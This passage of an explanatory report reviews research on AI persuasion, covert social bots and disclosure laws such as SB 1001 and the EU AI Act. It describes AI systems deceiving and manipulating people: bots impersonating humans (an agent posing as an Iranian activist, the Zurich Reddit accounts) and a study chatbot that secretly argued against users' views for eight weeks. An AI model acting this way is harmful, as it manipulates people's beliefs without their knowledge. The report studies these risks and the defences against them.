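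The researchers think AI persuades by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The people the persuaders talked to could hardly tell which claims were false.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' number of claims by about 1.6, or 54%, to between four and five per conversation. Yet they were as persuasive as the limited AI, which made 12.

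*Just the Facts* (2026) also found that evidence matters, this time in conversations about conspiracy theories. A model told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counter-arguments was much less persuasive than the other versions. One told to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive wrote about half as much as the standard version and had about the same effect.

These results are less alarming for bots that leave short public comments than the headline suggests. Even the limited AI had more than six turns with each person, totalling around 350 words, and that person had agreed to the conversation and was paid for it. "High Five" used comments of about ten words, enough for one claim at most. The reply networks on X never answered people who wrote back. The Zurich bots were closer to the experiment, since their comments had a median length of 226 words and replied to people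 who had asked for counter-arguments.

The results give more reason to worry about bots that hold conversations, like the agent that impersonated an Iranian activist on Telegram. But that agent talked to people who thought they knew the activist, while Hackenburg and colleagues' participants talked to strangers.

Much of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An operator who wanted to swing an election would need to reach people shortly before the vote or contact them repeatedly.

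### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Arguing with people repeatedly may not do much to persuade them if the argument is hidden inside other conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one conversation that was openly meant to persuade them.

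| | Change in attitude | Change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

It would be a mistake to conclude that open argument is 21 times as persuasive as hidden argument. The hidden version depended on users to raise the subject, and most people don't often talk to a chatbot about economic policy. Suppose a hidden argument works exactly as well as an open one whenever it takes place. The average effect would then be

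share of people who have the conversation × effect of the conversation

With the figures in standard deviations, a share of about 9% (0.034/0.36) would be enough to explain the result. The low average could therefore come from weak arguments, few opportunities to make them, or both.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. A social bot can't either, but unlike their chatbot, it can raise a subject itself. The reply networks did this under posts that already had readers. But users can scroll past an unwanted comment in a second, whereas they would normally read a chatbot's answer to a question they had asked.

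The same formula shows how much inattention reduces a comment's average effect. If a comment would move an attentive reader by 2 points, but only one viewer in 50 reads it attentively, the average effect is 0.04 points. Both numbers are invented, but the real ones would have to be very different for a network of brief replies to move public opinion much.

Neither experiment tested whether bots can make an opinion look popular, which seems to be the main aim of operations like "High Five". Twenty short comments that all support the president contain hardly any information, but a reader may take them as a sign of what other people think. One-to-one conversations and deltas can't measure that effect.

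Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong persuasion results in studies have not carried over to the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks this is probably right but stresses how hard it is to know what current systems can do. Linch's caution seems justified. The failures of known operations are good evidence that bots struggle to find an audience, but an operation that quietly persuaded people would be much harder to spot than one that got no likes.

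### Does it help to know that it's a bot?

Evidence is mixed for the common assumption that a bot persuades only as long as nobody recognises it, and one result suggests otherwise.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but only some participants knew this, while the others thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade a machine because they considered its opinion fixed. People may argue harder about politics than about exercise, so the result might not apply to an election.

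Labeling a political message as AI-generated seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, Hedrih (2026) reports on an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Most participants believed the label they saw, and the messages moved their views on public policies by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

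Warnings may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that AI can be persuasive in two studies with 3,208 people, and found that it offered some protection. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, but the estimate was imprecise and doesn't rule out a reduction in persuasion of up to six points, or about half the effect.

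All of these experiments concern arguments, which a reader can judge without knowing who made them. But a claim to have survived abuse or to be a worried voter in Ohio is worthless if the author is a program, and so is a crowd of commenters if one operator controls them all. Disclosure would probably do far more against these uses of bots than against a well-argued reply, although none of these studies tested this.

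### Laws that require disclosure

California's bot law, SB 1001, has been in force since July 2019. *Sleeper Social Bots* quotes it as an early attempt to deal with the problem. The law makes it illegal to mislead someone in California about a bot's artificial identity, but only if the operator intends to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

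These conditions exclude much of what the bots in this report did. The network that replied to posts about the 2024 elections might well have broken the law. Comments blaming data centres for high electricity bills probably wouldn't break it, because they don't sell anything or concern a vote. The Zurich comments fall outside the law for the same reason. The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all or nearly all automated, so it doesn't cover an employee who pastes ChatGPT's comments into accounts by hand.

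In the European Union, the main disclosure rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. It applies whether or not a sale or an election is involved. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

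The duty to disclose AI-written text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A covert operator would find it hard to claim this exception, because nobody takes public responsibility for a fake account's posts. It is also unclear whether a ten-word comment praising a politician "informs the public".

The Act separately bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That would be hard to prove for a single comment or for a campaign whose posts hardly anyone read.

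Both laws cover operators abroad. California's applies if the person the bot communicates with is in California, and the AI Act applies to providers and users of AI outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. But to enforce either law, a court or regulator has to identify the operator and have some way to make them pay a penalty. The operator of the election network is still unknown. US investigators traced Meliorator to RT, but no disclosure law played a part in stopping it.

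The laws matter more to businesses with a reputation and assets to protect, such as a marketing agency that wants European clients. A covert operator abroad faces a more immediate risk from a platform's own rules, because the platform can suspend an account without knowing who owns it. Reddit, for example, banned the Zurich accounts before anyone had publicly named the researchers.
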